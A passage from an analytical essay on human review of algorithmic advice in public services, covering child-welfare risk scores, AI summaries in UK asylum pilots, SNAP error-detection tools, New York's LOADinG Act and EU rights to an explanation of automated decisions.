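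Staff coped well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often, however low the displayed score was. The results of the visits supported their judgement. In the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they followed up, compared with 15% of the others they followed up.

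Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. They were more sceptical of the mistaken labels but still visited most of the families. "Mistake" here means only that correct data would have produced a lower score. Some of the families may have needed a visit anyway, and staff may have declined to investigate others for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the 43% they did not investigate should not be read as the share of errors they caught.

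De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. Workers had the caller's account and could look up the original records, where the missing entries were still visible. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well. It may also have helped that the screen didn't explain the score, since a list of reasons could have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

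Officials elsewhere have handled faulty advice less successfully. Albright describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, in which people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. These errors changed the sentences that judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these Maryland judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh but follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences.

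### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

A separate group of researchers, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, studied whether Allegheny's staff reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities, and first published their results in 2022. After the county sent them corrected data that April, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The figures cover reports on which staff had a choice. The ratio is the rate for Black children divided by the rate for white children.

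| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone, so the researchers could fairly say that workers reduced the algorithm's disparities. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap was about the same before the county adopted it, so almost nothing changed in practice for Black families in Pittsburgh.

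The simulation also inflates the gap in percentage points. "Tool alone" means an investigation for every child the tool rated high-risk, which is 58% of all the children. Staff carried out fewer investigations than that, and a stricter cut-off would have given different rates for both groups. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio between the groups was also higher.

In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it. With the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, so Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was better. They were also cautious because the tool predicts events such as placement in care, and a child is less likely to be placed in care if nobody investigates. The decision to investigate therefore affects the outcome used to measure the decision's accuracy.

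### An experiment in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided that problem by using hospital records. *Better Together?*, most recently revised in February 2026, reports a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Small teams of social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a risk score for some families, chosen at random, but not for the others.

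The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. It summarised the family's past contact with the authorities and took no account of the new allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score, but nobody had to follow it. Teams recorded it in the notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury afterward. That estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The most extreme cases fell by 60%, which is more striking, but the researchers had not registered that analysis in advance.

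The teams achieved this without investigating more families. More surprisingly, they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often either. Their decisions barely varied with the score, with or without the tool. An auditor who measured how closely staff followed the scores would have concluded that they ignored the tool.

The score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The teams' notes mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often, along with words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think that because the score summarised a family's history, the team was free to ask what had changed. The benefits were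 concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes contained a question mark or words such as "unclear".

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires an investigation of certain allegations whatever the score. The researchers instead simulated one, using assumptions that favored the algorithm. For example, they assumed that no child would have suffered if the algorithm had skipped a family that staff investigated. Even then, the simulated algorithm did no better than staff using the tool. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than staff did without the tool.

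The results by race look good, but they rest on very few children. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-risk children, a gap that nearly disappeared when teams had the score. The sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the calculation.

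### What Michigan's two error rates can show

The audit of Michigan's MIDAS system that Crootof, Kaminski and Price cite found an error rate of 93% for automated fraud findings and 44% for those in which a person took part. These rates do not show that human involvement cut errors by about half.

Both percentages describe findings of fraud, and a reviewer who rejects a false accusation removes it from the total. Of 100 automated accusations, 93 would be false and 7 true. If reviewers kept all 7 true ones, they would have to reject about 94% of the false ones, leaving about 5.5, for false accusations to make up 44% of the remaining total.

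The two sets of cases probably differed, although the reviewers may have been that good. MIDAS accused people who had not answered its questionnaire, so their files contained nothing to contradict the software. The files that reached a person may more often have included the claimant's account, which would have made many of the accusations sounder, or easier to dismiss, from the start. To separate the two explanations, the state would have had to send a random sample of the automated cases to staff and count how many accusations they rejected.

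The audit rates also cover only accusations that ended in a finding, so they don't show how much fraud reviewers wrongly let through.

### Override rates on record

Officials' willingness to depart from a recommendation varies widely between systems. The Kentucky figure below is calculated from the 32% baseline and the 50% increase.

| System | Period | Cases counted | Override rate | Source | What the rate leaves unknown |
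|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, Dane County | Interim trial data, published 2024 | 948 bail hearings with the recommendation on view | 24.5% | Ben-Michael and colleagues | Whether other judges would behave in the same way |
| Bail recommendations, Kentucky | June 2011 to 2013 | Low-risk and moderate-risk cases | About 52% | Albright; McKay | How many of these defendants paid and went home |
| "Mandatory" label, Allegheny County | August 2016 to December 2017 | Labelled reports on which staff had a choice | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues | How many more workers wanted to decline but could not get a supervisor's approval |
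| VioGén, Spain | Audit reported in 2025 | Police assessments of domestic violence risk | 5% | EDPS | How many recommendations were wrong, and whether officers raised or lowered the risk |

These rates don't measure how many wrong recommendations the officials caught, so ranking officials by them doesn't show who reviews best. Kentucky's judges overrode about half of the recommendations and Spain's police overrode one in twenty. But the Kentucky law called for judges to abandon what had been their normal practice, whereas Spanish officers may mostly have received advice they already agreed with.

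Dane County is the only one of the four with a proper baseline, because researchers know how often the judge's decisions differed from recommendations the judge never saw. Any agency could measure this by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. At Poland's employment service, some local managers discouraged changes, so a count of overrides would be a poor guide to how often advisers doubted a classification.

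### Why results differ between offices

Child protection staff in both Allegheny and Colorado knew what the caller had alleged, information the software lacked. The PSA, by contrast, draws on age and criminal history, which a judge could presumably learn without it. This would explain why the score helped Colorado's teams but did not measurably help the judge in Dane County. It also fits Michigan, where staff could do little with a file that contained only the software's flag.

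Extra information isn't enough, though. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had more information than the algorithm but still made worse decisions when they overrode it. Work by Kleinberg and colleagues, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, suggests one reason. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, which is the most vivid fact in the file but not the best predictor of risk. As a result, they released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too strict with low-risk people accused of something serious.

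The time officials spend on a case explains less than one might expect about how they use AI advice. Bail judges and child protection teams both often decide in minutes. In the Colorado trial, almost all the benefit came from cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes. But the trial did not assign discussion times at random, and teams talk longer about difficult families, whose cases benefit most from a summary of the records. A manager therefore can't conclude that adding ten minutes to every case would protect more children.

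Working in a group may have helped. In Colorado, several people had to agree on each decision, whereas a judge decides alone. Racial and other gaps shrank more in larger teams on some measures, but again nobody assigned team sizes at random.

Judges and social workers also have different aims. A sentencing judge has to consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so a study may count a reasonable departure from the prediction as a failure. The Colorado researchers measured harm to children, which is close to what the social workers were trying to prevent. Some of the contrast between courts and child protection may therefore come from how the studies measured success rather than from how officials used the advice.

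Incentives affected how easily staff could disagree with the AI's advice. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, yet they declined a third of these investigations. In Colorado, staff faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Both agencies had told staff, in effect, that their own judgement counted. No study has varied incentives while keeping everything else constant, so their importance remains a reasonable guess.

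The evidence on blame is better, because in Kentucky the recommendation changed while the risk calculation did not. It also suggests that before an agency writes any recommendation, it can ask which mistake its staff will have to answer for. In Ruth's housing office, an audit may turn up a wrongful payment with the caseworker's name on it, but a wrongful refusal comes to light only if Ruth appeals. Refusing is already safer for the caseworker, and software that recommends refusal helps her justify it.

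The agency could use the same mechanism in Ruth's favour. If a written rule required staff to average four-weekly pay over the year whenever the payslips show two paydays in a month, the caseworker who paid Ruth would be following policy, and an auditor who disagreed would have to raise that with whoever wrote the rule.

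## AI as a tool to save staff time

Ruth's housing office could give up risk scores and recommendations and still use AI on every claim. Software could read the payslips, summarise the file and write up phone calls. The office would then say that AI only saves staff time and leaves the decisions to people. DWP made a similar promise about its Universal Credit trial.

That sentence usually merges three claims, which need different evidence.

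- *AI shortens clerical work.* The agency has to time whole cases with and without the tool, including the minutes that somebody spends checking and correcting its output.
- *Staff keep the decision.* This takes evidence of what caseworkers read, and of whether they would notice if the output were wrong. A job description won't do.
- *Nobody loses a job.* Only staffing records over several years can show this, because an agency can shrink without dismissing anyone if it leaves posts empty when people retire.

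An agency could keep every caseworker and give each of them twice as many files. This would protect jobs and save time per claim, but it would make it much harder for anyone to think about any individual claim.

### Six tools and what they can get wrong

Each of the main tools takes over a different piece of clerical work, and each could mislead Ruth's caseworker in its own way.

| Tool | Work it shortens | What could go wrong in Ruth's claim |
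|---|---|---|
| Document extraction | Copying figures from payslips | It copies the amount and drops the pay interval |
| Case search | Finding the rule that applies | It returns the rule on monthly pay and misses the one on four-weekly pay |
| Summary | Reading the file | It mentions the income for May and omits the second payday |
| Note-taking | Writing up a phone call | Ruth says "every four weeks" and the note says "monthly" |
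| Drafted decision | Writing the letter and the reasons | It gives fluent reasons for the wrong result |
| Error flag | Choosing which files to check | It treats the second payday as undeclared income |

Extraction looks like the most harmless of these, but the other tools may all depend on it. Suppose it reads 98% of fields correctly and a claim has 20 fields that matter. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so one file in three contains at least one wrong entry. (Clerks mistype figures too, and the agency should compare the software with them rather than with perfection.)

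Error flags are the odd ones out, since they tend to create work. Somebody has to open each flagged file.

### How a summary steers without recommending anything

Here is a summary of Ruth's file: "Claimant works as a cleaner. Payslips and tax records agree that her May income was 85% over the limit." Everything in it is accurate and it makes no recommendation, but it omits that she is paid every four weeks, so a caseworker who reads only this summary will refuse the claim.

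An omission is harder to catch than a false statement. A caseworker can check a statement on the screen against the file, but she has no particular reason to look for a fact that is missing from the screen.

In the opinion of lawyers quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, two tools in the UK asylum system "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just indexing or organising existing text. The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks relies on much the same distinction.

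### The Home Office's asylum pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested two AI tools for asylum decisions between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a search assistant that finds and summarises the government's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (Home Office, 2025) compares officials who used the tools with officials who did not.

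| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) on reviewing transcripts | 37 minutes on policy research |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |

If 23 minutes is a 32% saving, reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. That is a useful saving if the estimate is accurate. But the officials timed themselves, the ministry chose units that happened to be available, and the comparison group for summaries had only 15 people.

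The 23-minute figure also seems to leave out the time of the technical specialists who checked every summary before any official saw it, because it comes from the officials' own logs. The specialists removed 9% of the summaries because of inaccuracies or missing information. If a specialist needed 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the ministry would save no staff time. Without that check, a rollout to 10,000 cases would give officials about 900 faulty summaries, if the same rate held.

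The evaluation's most reassuring finding is that the summaries made decisions neither better nor worse. Quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. However, the summaries had already passed inspection, so the finding is weak evidence of how a bad summary would affect decisions. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size. For the most common nationality, outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups, but the ministry acknowledged that its numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

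Even with the faulty summaries gone, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information. If that percentage comes from the 26 survey responses, it represents six people. Only 42% said the summary gave them the right amount of information. Some complained that it had no references to the transcript, so they had to hunt for the passage behind each statement, and a few said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, but this was a poor choice because page numbers make checking quick.

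None of the officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision, or that it could, because it replaced no stage of the process. I find this hard to reconcile with the time saved, because it isn't obvious how officials could finish a third sooner if they read the transcript as closely as before. Some of the time may have been saved harmlessly, since users said the summary reminded them what the claim was about. But people can't report the influence of a fact they never saw, and some participants in the American hiring experiment followed biased recommendations that they had rated as poor.

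The search tool has a better safeguard because officials must open the full policy note before they rely on it. Users said the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

By April 2026 an MP was asking how the ministry monitored the "early stages of use" of both tools. The minister's reply, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, stated that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. That is true of the tool's formal role, but officials might still have decided differently after reading the whole transcript. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by Open Rights Group, the campaign organisation behind the legal opinion, calls for published findings, independent review and comprehensive guidance for caseworkers. The group's earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), warns that summaries may be less accurate where the applicant's first language isn't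 English, which must be true of a large share of asylum interviews. According to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, the ministry does not tell applicants when it uses the tools, so the people best placed to notice a missing fact don't know there is a summary to check.

### Care records and social work notes

A summary can also treat groups differently through its choice of words. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took real case notes on 617 people who received adult social care, changed only the person's gender in copies of them, and had language models summarise both versions. The test produced almost 30,000 pairs of summaries.

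Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more directly than women's and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men. In one pair with identical records, it described the man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council could therefore introduce or avoid the problem through its choice of supplier, probably without knowing it.

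The study compared texts, so it can't show that women would have received less care. But this could easily happen, because councils allocate care according to need, and a social worker who reads "independent" in a summary has less reason to offer a visit. No single summary would look wrong to the social worker. She would have to compare both versions to notice the difference, and only a test would give her both.

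AI note-taking can introduce errors into the record itself, before anyone summarises it. In a study published in 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, social workers in English and Scottish councils said that transcription tools saved them a meaningful amount of time. They also described serious mistakes, including a note that attributed suicidal thoughts to someone who had never mentioned any. Interviews like these can't show how often such errors occur. But a wrong note is harder to correct than a wrong summary, because a summary can be checked against its source, while a conversation may leave no other record. A social worker can check the note against her memory that afternoon, but a colleague who opens the file a year later has only the note to go on.

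### Food assistance, where errors cost states money

US states hope AI will save them money as well as time. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps more than 37 million people buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits and the states run the programme. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits themselves. Their share will be 5% for an error rate between 6% and 8%, 10% for a rate between 8% and 10%, and 15% for anything higher, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* puts the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.6%.

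The SNAP payment error rate counts money paid above or below the correct amount, and most of these errors are honest mistakes. It does not count people whom the state wrongly turns away. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attributes this point to an analysis by the Brookings Institution.

A hypothetical state shows why the omission matters. It pays out $1 billion in food aid a year, $81 million of it in error, so its error rate is 8.1% and its share of the cost is 10%, or $100 million. It then refuses $4 million in doubtful claims, half of which would have been paid in error and half of which families were entitled to. Errors fall to $79 million out of $996 million, or 7.9%, and the state's share drops to 5%, or about $50 million. The refusals halve the state's bill even though they wrongly deny families $2 million in food aid.

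If caseworkers know that a wrongful payment damages the rate and a wrongful refusal doesn't, an AI flag on a doubtful file pushes them toward refusal, even if no state intends this.

In November 2026, Proof News published Rebecca Plevin's investigation into the tools that states are buying. According to Marketplace's summary, she found that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to catch mistakes before benefits go out. The details below come largely from Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, which relays the investigation.

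Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case. A senior official told state senators in March that it had performed 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake reports that those reviews found $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 per review. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the same sum to about 1,500 of the reviews, or $100 per review. This discrepancy matters less than the fact that the errors are only potential. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was at risk or how many hours staff spent on false alarms.

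MiCARA adds reviews that nobody used to carry out, because the department could previously check only a small number of cases by hand. Calling it a time-saver would therefore be misleading. The extra reviews could be a good thing, as long as staff correct underpayments as readily as overpayments. A spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. People are cautious about such assurances because the same state made false accusations of fraud through MIDAS.

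Nevada has spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that gives each case a risk score. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Both SAS and the state have an interest in the system appearing successful. West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects to have it fully working by early 2027.

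Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a similar purpose. The state signed its AI contract on 11 September, and the available reports on SNAP error rates only cover the months up to May, so we can't use them to judge the software yet. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the effort has backfired, because the unofficial error rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61% in successive reports.

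### The rule that a public employee decides

Unlike most benefit programmes, SNAP has a law about who the human decision-maker must be. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which supervises the programme, only *merit system personnel*, public employees whom the state hires and promotes on ability under civil service rules, may conduct eligibility interviews and make the final decision. States that give these tasks to anyone else risk losing federal funds. In 2009 the USDA raised concerns that outsourcing had made enrolment more complex and cumbersome.

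The current guidance on automation, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), builds on that rule. States need only notify the agency about certain bots that follow fixed rules. In Georgia, for example, a bot fills in some renewal applications and marks mismatches, and a merit employee then reviews the case and renews it. States need advance approval to use AI. The request must show how the design reduces bias and explain how the AI will affect programme access and employees' duties. It must also describe how the state will audit individual actions when someone appeals, and how it will monitor accuracy and equity over time.

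These are demanding questions. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil rights organisation, has asked the state whether it obtained this approval for its tool.

Some adverse steps are automatic even in a programme that reserves eligibility decisions for people. The same guidance lists a Texas bot that works without human judgement. If death records exactly match a person who lives alone, the bot updates the case and sends a notice that benefits will stop. The rule is sensible in nearly every case, but the notice would distress someone whom a clerk had recorded as dead by mistake.

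The merit rule may be loosening. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, a memo of 14 May 2026, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service says it is reviewing the requirement and invites states to propose trials in which other staff certify applicants. The memo doesn't mention AI, but a state could end up with one contractor's software checking files that another contractor's employees approve, and it would still be literally true that people decide.

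The rule has never said how carefully the employee must look, so a ten-second click could satisfy it.

### A drafted ruling in Nevada

Nevada's unemployment agency planned to use AI for much more than flagging possible errors for caseworkers. Fast Company's *States are turning their public benefits systems over to AI* reported in January 2025 that a Google system would analyse transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend to hearing officials whether a person should get benefits. According to Gizmodo's 2024 report, the system would also draft the ruling, and officials hoped to cut the writing time from several hours to about five minutes in some cases. They promised that a person would review every ruling.

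A legal aid organisation in Nevada objected that savings on that scale were possible only if the review was cursory. The objection is sound, because somebody who wasn't at a one-hour hearing has to read or hear most of the record to confirm that a ruling describes it accurately. An official who conducted the hearing can check a draft faster because she remembers the testimony. A good draft could save her a fair amount of typing, though she still has to notice what it leaves out.

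Writing a ruling also helps a referee decide the case. A referee who has to explain why she disbelieved a witness may discover that she has no good reason. If AI drafts the explanation for her, she may never find this out. Staff still write their own explanations when they use Michigan's tool or Nevada's own SNAP system, but not when AI drafts the ruling. I would therefore want much stronger evidence of careful review before accepting that people still decide those appeals.

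### New York's LOADinG Act

New York tried to write two of the promises into one law, the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act*, which the governor signed in December 2024. The act required meaningful human review of certain automated systems and forbade state agencies to use them to displace employees. The New York State Senate's text of the act covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decision-making, so an agency could not have avoided the requirements by calling its tool an aid. An earlier version of the bill defined meaningful review as review by trained people who understand the system's risks and have the authority to alter the decision.

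The two promises have since come apart. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traces what happened.

| Date | Human review | Job protection |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required | State agencies |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State agencies |
| December 2025 | Partly restored | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

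Neither version of the review requirement took effect. The job protections, which expire in July 2028, now apply to nearly every public employer in the state.

Sources disagree about whether the first amendment to New York's LOADinG Act, in February 2025, kept human review. NYSUT (2025), a teachers' union that wanted the law extended, stated that the change made AI systems subject to continued human review. *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, in the legal newsletter Byte Back, reports that the amendment replaced human review and impact assessments with a list of hiring software and an inventory of AI systems. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that dislikes the law for other reasons, agrees with Byte Back. The union seems to have been describing the act as first signed.

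The surviving protections forbid agencies from transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job. The Manhattan Institute argues that this rules out almost any gain in productivity. This may be an overstatement, because the law's definition of AI excludes basic automation, and no published dispute has yet tested whether a tool that shortens a duty also "transfers" it. The ban could help Ruth indirectly by stopping an agency from handing her caseworker's decision to software, but it would not make the caseworker read the payslips.

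### The case for efficiency

Delay harms people, and critics of these tools don't always give that harm enough weight. Ruth's rent is due whether or not the office has reached her file, and a careful decision does little to help her if it comes after she has been evicted. Claimants with no savings are usually the ones hurt most by waiting.

Small time savings can also have a large effect on a backlog. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a month and can decide 950. The backlog grows by 50 every month, so after two years 1,200 more people are waiting. If software cuts the time per claim by 5%, the same staff can decide 1,000 a month and the backlog stops growing. If it cuts the time by 10%, they can decide about 1,055 and the backlog shrinks.

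In FedScoop's *AI can help government work better*, Paul Decker, who runs the research company Mathematica, writes that eligibility workers spend much of their day reading blurry photographs of pay stubs and retyping the figures into several systems. He imagines a "copilot" that extracts the figures, checks them against the rules and drafts letters in plain language, while the caseworker stays in control and spends her time on complicated cases. Officials in King County, Washington, estimate that an AI tool cut the time to black out personal details on an application for a property tax exemption from 30 minutes to under five seconds. This task is almost purely clerical, because although the tool needs to hide the right details, it has no influence on who gets the exemption.

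Larger studies have also found time savings. The Manhattan Institute cites an experiment in which generative AI cut the time professionals spent on routine writing by about 40% and improved the result. It also cites a trial with 20,000 UK civil servants, who reported saving 26 minutes a day. Self-reported figures like this may be too high, but the savings would still matter unless the error were large.

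Saving staff time can also improve accuracy. People who retype figures all day make mistakes, and a tired clerk could leave out how often Ruth is paid as easily as software could. If software did the typing, the clerk might have time to ask why a cleaner appears to earn twice as much in May. This is the best argument for the tools, but it holds only if the clerk gets that time.

### Where the saved minutes go

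An agency can use the time AI saves to review cases for longer, decide more cases or employ fewer staff, but it can use each saved minute only once. Suppose an asylum decision takes six hours and an AI summary saves 23 minutes of reading, which is 32% of the reading time and about 6% of the total. A unit with 100 officials could spend another 23 minutes considering each case, decide nearly 7% more cases, or manage with six fewer people.

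Advocates sometimes promise several benefits from the same saved time. Decker writes that AI can help agencies expand capacity without expanding payrolls, and also that it frees caseworkers for complex situations. An agency can do some of each, but time spent on extra cases isn't available for complex ones. Critics of AI in government have noted that people rarely track the money involved. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, counts more than 1,500 public AI contracts in the UK with a reported value of £3.35 billion. The Home Office's evaluation reports how much time its officials saved but not how they used it. It concludes that judging value for money would require a larger sample and a fuller account of costs.

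Agencies under staffing pressure will most likely use the time AI saves to increase caseloads. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are adopting AI partly to reduce workers' caseloads, but they are doing so as federal law raises their costs. A manager facing those costs who gains 10% in capacity will find it hard to let staff keep the extra time instead of assigning them more cases.

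Daily targets can reduce the time spent on hard cases even when nobody intends this. For example, a caseworker might handle 20 files in a 450-minute working day: 15 easy ones at 10 minutes each and 5 hard ones at an hour each. If software takes over the easy files, she has time for seven or eight hard ones a day at the same pace. If her manager then lowers the target from 20 to 12, believing this to be generous, each hard case gets about 37 minutes instead of 60, even though the agency has kept its staff and automated only routine work.

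Shorter reviews don't always produce more errors, as the calculations for the invented agency showed, but an agency can't know their effect without measuring it. It should keep measuring, because Spatola found that reliance on direct answers grows over time.

The useful figures for checking the claim about jobs are the number of staff, the number of vacancies the agency has stopped trying to fill, and the number of cases per worker. If the number of staff stays level while cases per worker double, the agency has kept its promise to staff but may not have kept its promise to claimants.

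### When "AI assists, people decide" is true

An agency can check the statement against what happens in its offices. For a benefits office like Ruth's, it is true when all of these hold:

- No refusal, suspension or reduction takes effect until a caseworker has opened the documents behind the summary, and the logs confirm that she did.
- The summary links each statement to its source, so that checking one takes seconds.
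- When the agency plants summaries that omit a decisive fact, caseworkers find it about as often as colleagues who have only the file.
- When the agency withholds the tool from a random sample of cases, decisions made with it turn out at least as accurate for every group large enough to measure.
- A caseworker can ignore the output or correct the record without extra forms or a supervisor's signature.
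- The time per case has fallen by no more than the clerical work that the tool removed. If software saves 23 minutes of reading and cases have become 50 minutes shorter, the other 27 minutes came from somewhere, and the agency should find out what its caseworkers have stopped doing.

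## How affected people can challenge a decision

When Ruth receives her refusal letter, the caseworker and the team leader have already had the chance to stop the refusal, and nobody will look at her claim again unless she asks. The agency chooses which cases to review before a decision takes effect, and it pays for those reviews. After that, Ruth has to find the error herself, with less information than the caseworker had and with her rent already due.

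### From the letter to the tribunal

A successful challenge takes up to five steps, and people drop out at each of them.

1. *Notice.* The letter has to reach Ruth and tell her that she can challenge the decision, and by when. Someone who has moved, or who no longer checks an online account, can miss the deadline without knowing that there was one.
2. *Explanation.* She needs a reason specific enough to check. "Your income exceeds the limit" sounds final, and she may assume that she misread the rules.
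3. *Representations.* She gives her side and sends her payslips. People who have lost their payslips, or who can't write confidently in the agency's language, may stop here.
4. *Human reconsideration.* A second officer looks at the claim. If that officer reads the same two-line summary and confirms the refusal, Ruth may take it as proof that the agency was right.
5. *Independent appeal.* A tribunal outside the agency decides. Ruth may wait months for a hearing and lose a day's pay to attend it.

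### What the law guarantees

Three European provisions cover parts of this route.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects that rely on a contract or explicit consent | Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | All solely automated decisions with significant effects | The same, plus information about the decision |
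| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant effects that an agency bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the person considers that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22(3) of the EU GDPR does not cover automated decisions that a statute authorises, which are the ones a benefit claimant is most likely to face. Because Article 22C of the UK GDPR covers them, a British claimant may have clearer rights after an automated decision than a German claimant does, even though the UK now generally permits such decisions.

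Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, organisations must give people information when first collecting their data, on request, and when making an automated decision, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026). Some decisions, such as freezing a bank account, affect some people far more than others, so the draft encourages organisations to offer the safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell who will be significantly affected.

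Article 86 is the only one of the three that still applies if a caseworker was meaningfully involved. It entitles Ruth to an explanation but doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider her claim. Exceptions in EU or national law can limit this right, and it may be of little use before the Act's duties for listed systems begin in December 2027. None of the three provisions creates an independent appeal on whether Ruth qualifies for the allowance, so she has to rely on ordinary administrative law for that.

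### What an explanation has to contain

The leading ruling on explanations of automated decisions came from an Austrian dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused a woman the contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the rating, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the rating.

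In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person affected by an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated.

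The court reasoned that people can't contest a decision effectively if they don't understand why the organisation took it. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result.

That suggestion would not help everyone. Suppose the housing office told Ruth, "We would have approved your claim if your May income had been 46% lower." This would be true, but she would conclude that she had earned too much. If the office instead gave her the dates of the two payments it counted, she could cite them in an appeal.

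The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so an agency could argue that it does not apply if a caseworker properly considered the file. Ruth would then have to rely on Article 86 or on national rules about giving reasons.

### Trade secrets and fraud prevention

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the affected person's interest in an explanation against the interest in confidentiality. The court also found that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

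A housing office that buys its software therefore can't refuse to discuss the formula just because it belongs to the supplier. But disputing the secrecy would mean another procedure and another wait for Ruth. She may not need the formula, and her payment dates are not a trade secret.

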